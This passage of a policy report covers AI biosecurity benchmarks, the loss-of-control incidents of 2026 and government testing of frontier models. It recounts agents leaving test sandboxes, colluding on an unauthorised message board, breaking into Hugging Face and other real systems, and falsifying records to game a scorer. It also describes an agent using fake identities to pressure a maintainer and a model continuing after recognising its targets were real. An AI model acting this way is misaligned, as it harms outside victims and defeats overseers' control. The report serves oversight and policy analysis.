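*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer published in November, is similarly careful. The developer used only 107 of the test's 279 questions because the other 172 require images. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the developer treats the score as a measure of relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. A second test covers human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons, and the experts'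 comparison score comes from questions in their own specialities.

A study by Scale AI with SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley tested how well people did biology tasks with the help of AI models. Non-experts with AI did better than trained experts on several sets of tasks, and consistently better than people who had only internet search. All of the tasks were done on a computer, so the study is evidence of uplift only for that part of the work.

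As models improve, easier questions stop being useful for comparing them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many benchmark tasks no longer provide new information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk. An official who sees a score rise from 90% to 95% should therefore ask which questions account for the change.

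Chemistry has had less attention. A poison doesn't reproduce as a virus does, so the harm depends more on how much someone can make and release. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. The questions have both legitimate and harmful uses, and Scale keeps them private so that developers can't train models on them. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

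The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale's researchers expected the models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern. This suggests that the models are poor at judging what to refuse. It doesn't show that they helped anyone make a weapon, since answering an ambiguous chemistry question is often the right thing to do. FedScoop also gives no score for a novice with a search engine, so the 67% is weak evidence about uplift.

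### What the companies' thresholds mean

The companies' capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons broadly have two levels. The lower level is about AI helping novices, and it prompted the extra protections of 2025 that Bengio and colleagues describe.

The higher level covers much more dangerous users or weapons. Hersman quotes one threshold for a model that would give substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs" and another for a model that could enable a highly dangerous new kind of threat. In July 2026 she expected models to be close to having such abilities soon, so she evidently did not think any model had them yet.

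Whether a company says "we could not rule it out" depends on its tests and its tolerance for risk, as well as on the model. A company with weak tests might say it about a fairly harmless model, while a company with a high tolerance for risk might not say it about a dangerous one. An agency told that a model has or has not crossed a threshold therefore also needs the wording of the threshold and the results behind the decision.

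### How all of these findings can be true

Models can beat virologists at answering test questions and still fail to get novices through laboratory work. Specialists write the test questions in technical language, and each has an answer that can be marked, whereas a novice has to know what to ask and can't easily spot a wrong reply. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used AI more did no better in the cell-growing task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

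Errors also accumulate. An adviser that is right nine times out of ten would do very well on an exam, but a novice who needed twenty correct decisions in a row, and couldn't catch the adviser's mistakes, would succeed only about one time in eight. The same arithmetic applies to UK AISI's 32-step range, except that a model attacking a network can detect within seconds that a step has failed and try again, while in a laboratory finding out may take days.

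The company thresholds are also consistent with this picture, because companies act on test scores, which are bound to reach worrying levels before real-world ability does. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review by a researcher with about 15 years in and around biodefence, is mostly about the gap between what the tests measure and the actual risk.

### Will biology have its own Mythos?

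Some experts expect AI's biological abilities to arrive as suddenly as its cyber abilities did in 2026. Hersman takes seriously the growing concern about a "Bio Mythos Moment" as models improve at protein design and genomics. The Noahpinion blog post *AI biosecurity* adds that specialists have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would master their fields, and that defenders can't patch a human body the way they can patch software. It quotes the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who accepts that most designs for a dangerous virus would fail but worries about someone who can try a great many.

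There is some evidence that AI can already design working viruses. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. These viruses can't infect people. The models were much smaller than frontier models, so an agency that watches only the largest AI companies could miss a similar advance.

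Others think hands-on skill and materials will remain the main obstacles, and their best evidence is the low success rates in the trial. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that UK AISI has found models are getting better at biology questions but still struggle to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* warns of future risks but says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project or obtained materials for one.

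If the novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, a better chatbot won't help them much, but if they failed because the AI gave them bad advice, the next model may fix that. SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' chats and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire, so hands-on skill was not the only barrier. The results for the separate tasks also support this. Experts had expected growing cells to depend heavily on practice, but it was easier than they thought, even without AI. Assembling DNA was harder than expected, and the models often supplied the wrong sequences and materials for it. These findings weaken the argument that a lack of hands-on skill limits how much AI can help novices, but they don't address the problem of obtaining materials.

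The experts' forecasting record doesn't settle the matter, because they have erred in both directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, most of them predicted that AI would reach certain test scores years later than it did. Those who predicted the results of the Hong trial overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory.

On this evidence, a sudden jump in what models know and can design seems quite likely, and has partly happened. The number of people who can make a weapon is less likely to jump suddenly, because several obstacles would have to disappear at about the same time. Agencies would learn more from repeating the Hong trial with current models than from another set of exam questions.

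### What only the state knows, and what only the companies know

Intelligence agencies can connect a cyber intrusion to a foreign service or a criminal group, sometimes through intercepts that no company could obtain. They also know about undisclosed flaws and attacks. The AI companies know what their unreleased models can do without safeguards, and they have the account records. Security firms and victims hold much of the remaining evidence.

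Governments hold more of the relevant knowledge about biological and chemical weapons than about cyber attack, because they also have their own weapons scientists. When the head of MI5, Britain's security service, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the biological weapons threat, outsiders could not check how much secret evidence supported the warning. AI companies have the conversations people hold with their models, including those in which someone asks a series of questions that are each innocent on their own, and they know how the models answer with the filters off.

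Staff at AI companies can often recognise an attempt to attack a power station. A conversation about growing viruses is harder to judge, because a doctoral student and a would-be terrorist may ask almost the same questions. A government scientist might be able to tell them apart, but export-control law can make it risky for the company to share the conversation with the government.

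## Loss of control: a threat that starts without an attacker

Loss of control may involve no attacker, so an intelligence agency's usual questions about motive and ability don't help much. An AI agent, a model connected to software tools so that it can act as well as answer, may do the damage while working on a task its own developer set. The agency then has no hostile group to infiltrate and nobody to deter or arrest. Its questions become more like those of a chemical plant safety inspector, who asks what could go wrong, whether anyone would notice, and whether the off switch works.

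Intelligence agencies also don't normally look where most of the evidence is. They mainly collect information about foreigners, while the best-documented incidents of 2026 began in the test systems of American companies. To the victim, a break-in by a stray AI agent looks much like one by a criminal, so investigators acting on the first report may search for a human hacker when there isn't one.

### What people mean by loss of control

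The simplest cases are accidents caused by poor instructions or a faulty setup. An operator tells an agent something false, or leaves a connection open by mistake, and the agent does damage while following its instructions. There is good evidence that this happens, and most of what Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 is of this kind.

In other cases, an agent knows the limits of its task but exceeds them to finish it. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented example, but there were earlier ones. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent reported in December 2025 that it had made unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency.

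A much more serious possibility is that agents keep evading human correction, for example by hiding or running copies of themselves where their operators can't reach them. None of the 2026 incidents described here went that far. There is only fragmentary evidence of such behavior, such as agents trying to alter the records of what they had done.

People may also gradually hand over decisions to machines until nobody can check or reverse those decisions. This possibility has the least evidence, partly because there is no single event to report. In one small example, the research group METR had so much material from its investigation of the Hugging Face incident that it relied on AI agents to analyse it. The agents produced over a thousand pages and made errors that the human investigators did not catch for some time. An intelligence agency that adopts AI quickly, as NSPM-11 directs, could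 gradually hand over decisions in the same way. A search for forbidden actions would miss this, because each step would have been authorised.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), written for policymakers, rates cases by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Separate scales are useful because a case can rank high on one and low on the other. An agent with bad instructions could do serious damage in a minute, while one that evades correction for weeks might do very little.

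Incident counts combine all of these. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) gives a figure of more than 300 reported incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, based on data from an observatory that UK AISI funds. The count includes cases in which systems lied or ignored instructions, as well as cases in which they escaped their users' control. Some of the rise may be due to more reporting, since more people were using agents and the Hugging Face case was in the news.

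### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public. Another, which did most of what followed, was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to its technical report, OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them.

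The agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They accessed some of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in OpenAI training runs start leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet without permission |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to a test whose agents are using an improvised message board; the on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
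| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and starts containment |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

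*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a conference talk by OpenAI to describe how the company found out about the attack. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI's agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. They spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests never joined the board. But of the 533 that had been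 active there for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

METR's account of the motive relies largely on the step-by-step reasoning that the models write before they act, which is good evidence but not proof of why they acted. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for the test answers. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, so stealing them would have helped little. However, they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face for clues about that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented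 such a check. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway to help the group's research into cheating.

OpenAI's report, released the same day, still lists "solutions" among what the agents were looking for. In November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell also gave the version in which the agents stole answers. The difference matters for predicting such agents' behavior, because an agent looking for answers has a reason to stop once it has them, while agents studying a scorer may attack anything that could contain a clue.

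The extent of the incident is harder to settle. Russell says the agents took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that they compromised some of it. But OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, and it excluded this compromise, the events of May, and the question of whether its safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says it disclosed every important removal. METR could not run the main research model itself. It did much of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

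### Anthropic's disclosure of July 30

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment.

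Three different models were involved, and they behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.
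- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic regards these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model's aims to match what people want). This is a fair description of how the cases started, but it fits less well with Opus 4.7 carrying on after it had recognised that a company was real. Anthropic itself says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour. OpenAI, by contrast, concluded that its own incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

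The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The Hindustan Times reported that by September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed.

### The official definition of a control incident

In October 2026, three US agencies published a definition that gives officials and companies a common term. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident", "SI" being the administration's new term for AI. Each part of the definition excludes something:

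- "One or more SI agents" limits it to systems that act on their own towards a goal they have been given. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice doesn't count, but a group of agents working together does.
- The agents must take "significant uninstructed actions". Uninstructed means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an outsider plants hidden instructions that hijack an agent, the agencies treat what it then does as instructed. They don't say how serious "significant" is, and leave severity scores to future work.
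- The actions must compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". An agent can therefore cause an incident by breaking a rule that nobody wrote down.
- The operator must have imposed those measures to define the task or to ensure human oversight. An agent that carries out a reckless order exactly as given hasn't caused a control incident.

An incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. A case that OpenAI disclosed in November seems to fit. One of its agents wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

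The agencies distinguish a control incident, which starts with the AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system or its information. The same event can be both, as at Hugging Face, but a control incident could also involve an unauthorised payment or the movement of a machine.

The Hugging Face attack clearly meets the definition. Anthropic's cases are less clear, because the company had told its models to break into something without setting explicit limits on where they could look. These cases probably still count, since the models were implicitly limited to the simulation, and the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error.

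Investigators must rule out an adversary before applying the definition, so an agency may not know for weeks which kind of case it has. The definition also applies whether or not the operator could stop the agent, so many control incidents will not be loss of control as this report uses the term, and a gradual handover of authorised decisions would never qualify.

### From these incidents to a catastrophe

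The argument that such incidents point to something far worse begins with the claim that agents sometimes knowingly break the limits people set. Sceptics reply that the incidents happened in tests, with safeguards off and models told to hack. OpenAI and Anthropic say the protections on their public products would have detected or blocked the behaviour, which is a good reason not to expect it from a customer's chatbot. But OpenAI's agents had begun evading restrictions in May during ordinary training tasks, including filling in a spreadsheet. Companies also run their newest models internally before release, sometimes without those protections, so the test conditions are part of the real risk.

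A further claim is that better engineering won't end loss of control. Anthropic's three cases are the best evidence against this, because a correctly configured test environment would have prevented them all. But OpenAI's agents defeated controls that were in place. Misconfigurations are also common in any large computer system, so a safety plan that depends on nobody making a mistake is of little use.

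The argument also depends on agents continuing to resist once people try to stop them, and here the sceptics have a stronger case. The attack on Hugging Face slowed on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended simultaneously for reasons METR could not establish, and it ended the next day when Hugging Face cut off their access. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. OpenAI's agents put a lot of work into falsifying their records, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsified parts. In the cases METR saw, however, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a human. They were pursuing a test score, so they had little reason to survive beyond the test.

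Nobody at OpenAI tried to stop this attack while it was going on, because nobody there knew about it, so it provides little evidence of how the agents would have reacted to an attempt to stop them. Companies also want agents to persist through long and difficult tasks, and OpenAI acknowledges that persistence can amplify misaligned behaviour. This makes lasting evasion easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that such evasion has happened.

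Future agents would also need the ability and the access to cause a catastrophe. UK AISI's results on simulated networks suggest that agents' ability to break into systems is growing quickly. An agent that can break in will not necessarily do so. The newest of Anthropic's three models was the one that stopped, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three cases that it did not set up as an experiment. Access depends on what companies, armed forces and operators of vital services decide to connect to agents, so governments have considerable influence over it.

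Finally, people would have to fail to intervene in time. OpenAI noticed something wrong on July 19, six days after the attack had ended and three weeks after the first alert. It then took only about a day to begin containment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs.

If someone gives each of these five claims an 80% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. Lowering only the chance of lasting resistance to 10% brings the total down to about 4%. The claims aren't independent, but the calculation shows why two people can agree about everything that happened in July and still disagree strongly about the risk of catastrophe. Evidence that agents resist a real attempt to shut them down would do more to resolve that disagreement than many more break-ins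 would.

### Recognising a serious case early

An agency that wants early warning should therefore look for signs of persistence as well as damage. Agents that keep going after being told to stop, alter the records people use to supervise them, or run on computers their developer doesn't control would be more worrying than a larger break-in that ends when the test does. The agency would also need to know which unreleased models are running without safeguards and what they can access.

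The developer is usually the only one with full records of what the agents did, so it would have to tell the agency most of this. Victims and testing contractors hold other evidence. By July 16, Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but not who. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal service but not that they had attacked another company. An agency with both reports might have connected them before OpenAI did on July 20. In Anthropic's cases the victims had nothing to report, so finding the incidents depended on the company checking its own records.

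Such checks can be slow. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The author advises organisations to keep logs where agents can't change them, and to treat an agent's account of its own actions as an unproven claim. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this advice, but the falsified transcripts at OpenAI support it.

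Several published proposals would help governments prepare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates cases on a scale of loss-of-control risk. It puts the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and one from UK AISI's own testing, at Level 2. It also raises the question of what standards companies should follow for monitoring and disclosure. A shared scale would let officials compare new reports with earlier ones, but it wouldn't reveal facts that a company has withheld.

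METR has proposed that independent researchers investigate after each serious incident. According to The Decoder, the researchers would establish which safeguards were active, whether the AI agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also trace the behaviour to its cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned fix would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower investigations first to report the basic facts. An agency dealing with an emergency would need the findings of the narrower investigation within days.

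Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill" before an agent gets access to any system. The organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. It must test them as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. The drill takes few resources and directly tests whether agents persist after being told to stop. Its main weakness is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an agent that stops in a drill might not stop in an emergency.

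AI companies are also reportedly drawing up contingency plans for a catastrophic AI event (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*). In September, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway announced a declaration calling for compulsory tests before release and a legal ban on releasing systems that fail them. Such a rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of it.

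## Government testing of frontier models

The compulsory tests that the Finnish and Norwegian leaders want would be a big change for the United States and Britain, where government bodies test frontier models only because the companies agree. That agreement greatly affects what the testers can find out, as a hypothetical test shows.

### From the agreement to the finding

Before a government body tests an unreleased model, it can agree with the company on how long the testers will have, which version they will get and what they may tell others. The US Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after public release. The agreements did not include every frontier company or provide for any public account of the tests.

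The two sides also have to decide where the model will run. The simplest arrangement is to leave the weights on the company's computers and let the testers send requests over a network. This protects the weights, but the company may be able to read the requests. If the testers want to test the model as an agent, they also need a sandbox, a set of simulated computers cut off from their other systems.

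The testers then choose tasks, ideally based on a threat model. If most criminals fail because they get caught moving through a network, a test of that step is more useful than many more puzzles about finding flaws. Testers try to keep some tasks private so that developers can't train models on them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's July 2026 evaluation programme uses exclusive data for this kind of grading.

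Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, is probably the part of testing that takes the most skill. Testers give the model suitable tools, rewrite instructions that confuse it, let it work for longer and have it try again. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 96% chance in thirty. An attacker may need only one success, so a tester who stops after a few attempts will underestimate the danger.

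Testers should run the same tasks without safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and with them, to measure how much of that an ordinary customer could get. They also need to spend time trying to get round the safeguards, since a determined attacker would. UK AISI can switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that the US centre, CAISI, could likewise examine unreleased models with their protections reduced or removed.

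Testers then need to compare the score with human performance. For cyber tasks, they can time an expert, and for biology, they can run a trial with novices, as Hong and colleagues did. Both methods are slow and expensive, so UK AISI estimated most of the human times for its cyber tasks.

Someone also has to review the steps a model took to reach its result. Sayash Kapoor, who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older methods check whether an agent booked the right flight but can miss a huge mistake it made while booking. His comments were printed in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. He said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

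Finally, the testers write a finding. It is useful only if it states the model's version and date, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts, the computing power used and the human results used for comparison. The company normally needs the finding first, because only the company can fix the model or delay the release. Officials who defend networks or track hostile groups need it too, preferably with a plain statement of which attackers the finding applies to. The public may get a shorter version or nothing.

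### More time, internal models and secret questions

Findings that a model can't do something suffer most when testers have only a short time with it. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After thirty straight failures, that limit falls to about 10%. Testers with enough computers can run many attempts at once, but understanding an unfamiliar model and building tools for it still takes time. Longer access also lets them retest the model after the company makes a fix.

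Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, collect comments from staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One staff member points out that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

Testers can see some risks only if they have access to internal versions. O'Brien notes that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and never release some of them. The research model in the Hugging Face attack was one of these. Earlier access would also give agencies more warning. However, the company may keep training the model after the test, so the finding may not describe the version that customers eventually get.

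Classified questions let testers use real undisclosed software flaws, or the steps that weapons programmes actually get stuck on. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for anyone to train a model to pass. It also prevents adversaries from working out from the test which exploits the government can and can't detect, as Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*.

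But the model then has to run in a secure government facility, and the engineers best able to explain a strange result may not have clearance to see it. Hickok warns that some of a model's developers may never learn how it scored. Outsiders also can't check whether the questions were good.

### UK AISI's incident of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

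In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates aren't good estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

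No agent broke out of the sandbox. UK AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers to measure what a capable attacker could do. Some task instructions also contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. The error doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

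What the agents had been told is less clear. UK AISI says it had not specifically instructed the agent to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that OpenAI said its model had used the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited. Both statements could be true if the prompts differed.

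Government testing therefore carries its own risk, because testers have to run a dangerous system to measure what it can do. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun on July 25 and went unnoticed for up to three days. The institute then stopped all related tests, disabled internal access to its most capable models and began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. It is also adding live monitoring, stricter internet controls and checks that tasks are solvable. These measures seem clearly worthwhile, but they will slow testing, and tests that restrict a model's internet access may reveal less of what it can do.

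### Models that recognise tests, and tests that get old

UK AISI can't yet tell when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. The same doubt affects many other tests. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with a customer, so testers miss a bad tendency. It may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 apparently did in Anthropic's tests. Testers can reduce the problem by making a simulation more realistic, but the most realistic setting is the live internet, where mistakes can hurt real people.

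Even a good test soon becomes outdated, as UK AISI found with its Zero Energy range, which took five months to build. At the rate of progress the institute estimated in February, a test that takes that long to build will be used on models about twice as capable as those it was designed for. Testers can reduce this problem by designing each test for the models they expect when it is finished, and by starting the next test before then.

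### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Most of the order, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is about defending computer networks. Its third section, on testing, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access.

The benchmark is to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the director sets the threshold, decides which models exceed it, or does both. Rosen and O'Brien interpret it as a decision about individual models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based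 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and objects that the same official would set the standard and judge who meets it, without anyone outside to catch errors.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the security of vital services.

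The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The order makes 30 days the maximum and sets no minimum. Rosen and O'Brien's colleagues expect the government to use the same period to test the model and to find flaws in its own networks with it, which could leave less time for testing. They also want the framework to make clear how companies will act on a bad finding before releasing the model further, which the order does not address.

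The section ends by stating that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but officials keep the powers they have from other sources. In the same month, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos. A company deciding whether to take part in a voluntary test will presumably remember that, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' cooperation.

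The order's other main limit is its focus on cyber attack. A model that is outstanding at virology but mediocre at hacking could never count as covered. One of Rosen and O'Brien's colleagues would extend the order to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to the ability to speed up AI research. Adding loss of control would also be sensible, given the events of July. CAISI can test for other dangers under its separate agreements, but the order doesn't require any agency to do so.

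### The August framework and what is still secret

A White House official said the voluntary testing framework was complete by its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not released the framework, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

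By late August, the NSA's deputy director was saying that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a key role in the programme, but the deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies on September 1 to obtain the framework, the participants' names and the legal basis for the reviews. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) makes the group's case that the executive branch can now influence which companies release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. This is a plaintiff's account. The order's text makes participation voluntary, but outsiders can't check how voluntary it is in practice.

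The White House replied that parts of the testing must stay secret. A spokesperson added that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents.

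The refusal still revealed a little. On October 30 the government listed 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, from May, is the only record the government cites on legal authority.
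- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The dates suggest that officials were approving partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that reached the National Cyber Director's office, so companies probably propose customers and officials approve them, though the criteria for approval are unknown.

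The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with TecnoAndroid's report that only parts of the process, such as the benchmark, are classified. The case for hiding test questions is strong, and the case for hiding customer lists is reasonable, but it is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the programme's legal authority or what a company agrees to when it joins.

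### An intelligence agency, a standards body or an institute

The dispute over secrecy is partly a dispute over who should do the testing. The NSA, CAISSI and UK AISI represent three different answers.

| | NSA | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Can test with classified flaws and intelligence; outsiders see little | Leads only unclassified evaluations; could publish but has stopped | Publishes results, including its own mistakes |
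| Trust | Used to guarding secrets, but customers abroad may distrust a spy agency | Civilian, and industry's main contact in government | Developers let it switch off their filters |
| Skill | Strongest on cyber attack | Covers cyber, biology and chemistry with few resources | Builds its own simulated networks |
| Independence | Has its own uses for hacking tools | Close to the White House | Part of a government department; needs companies' consent |

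The best argument for having the NSA test frontier models is that it already knows what skilled foreign hackers can do and knows about undisclosed security flaws. A civilian tester might be impressed by an exploit that the NSA has seen many times, or miss the importance of a new one. The agency also has cleared staff and secure computers.

However, the NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it may have a use for a flaw that a model finds, while the public would be safer if someone fixed it. Hickok objects to an intelligence agency helping to decide which organisations get early access to the most capable models, under an order that requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives congressional auditors no role. She expects this to damage trust at home and abroad.

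A civilian standards body does not collect intelligence and can explain its methods, so companies and universities can repeat its tests and find mistakes. But it needs political support to publish unwelcome findings. CAISI's budget is also only about an eighth of UK AISI's.

UK AISI's record is the best evidence that a state tester can work with companies and still publish its findings. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave it models with their filters off, and it named both companies when those models misbehaved. Its testing still depends on the companies' consent, and a company unhappy with a finding could offer less access next time. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard for outsiders to detect.

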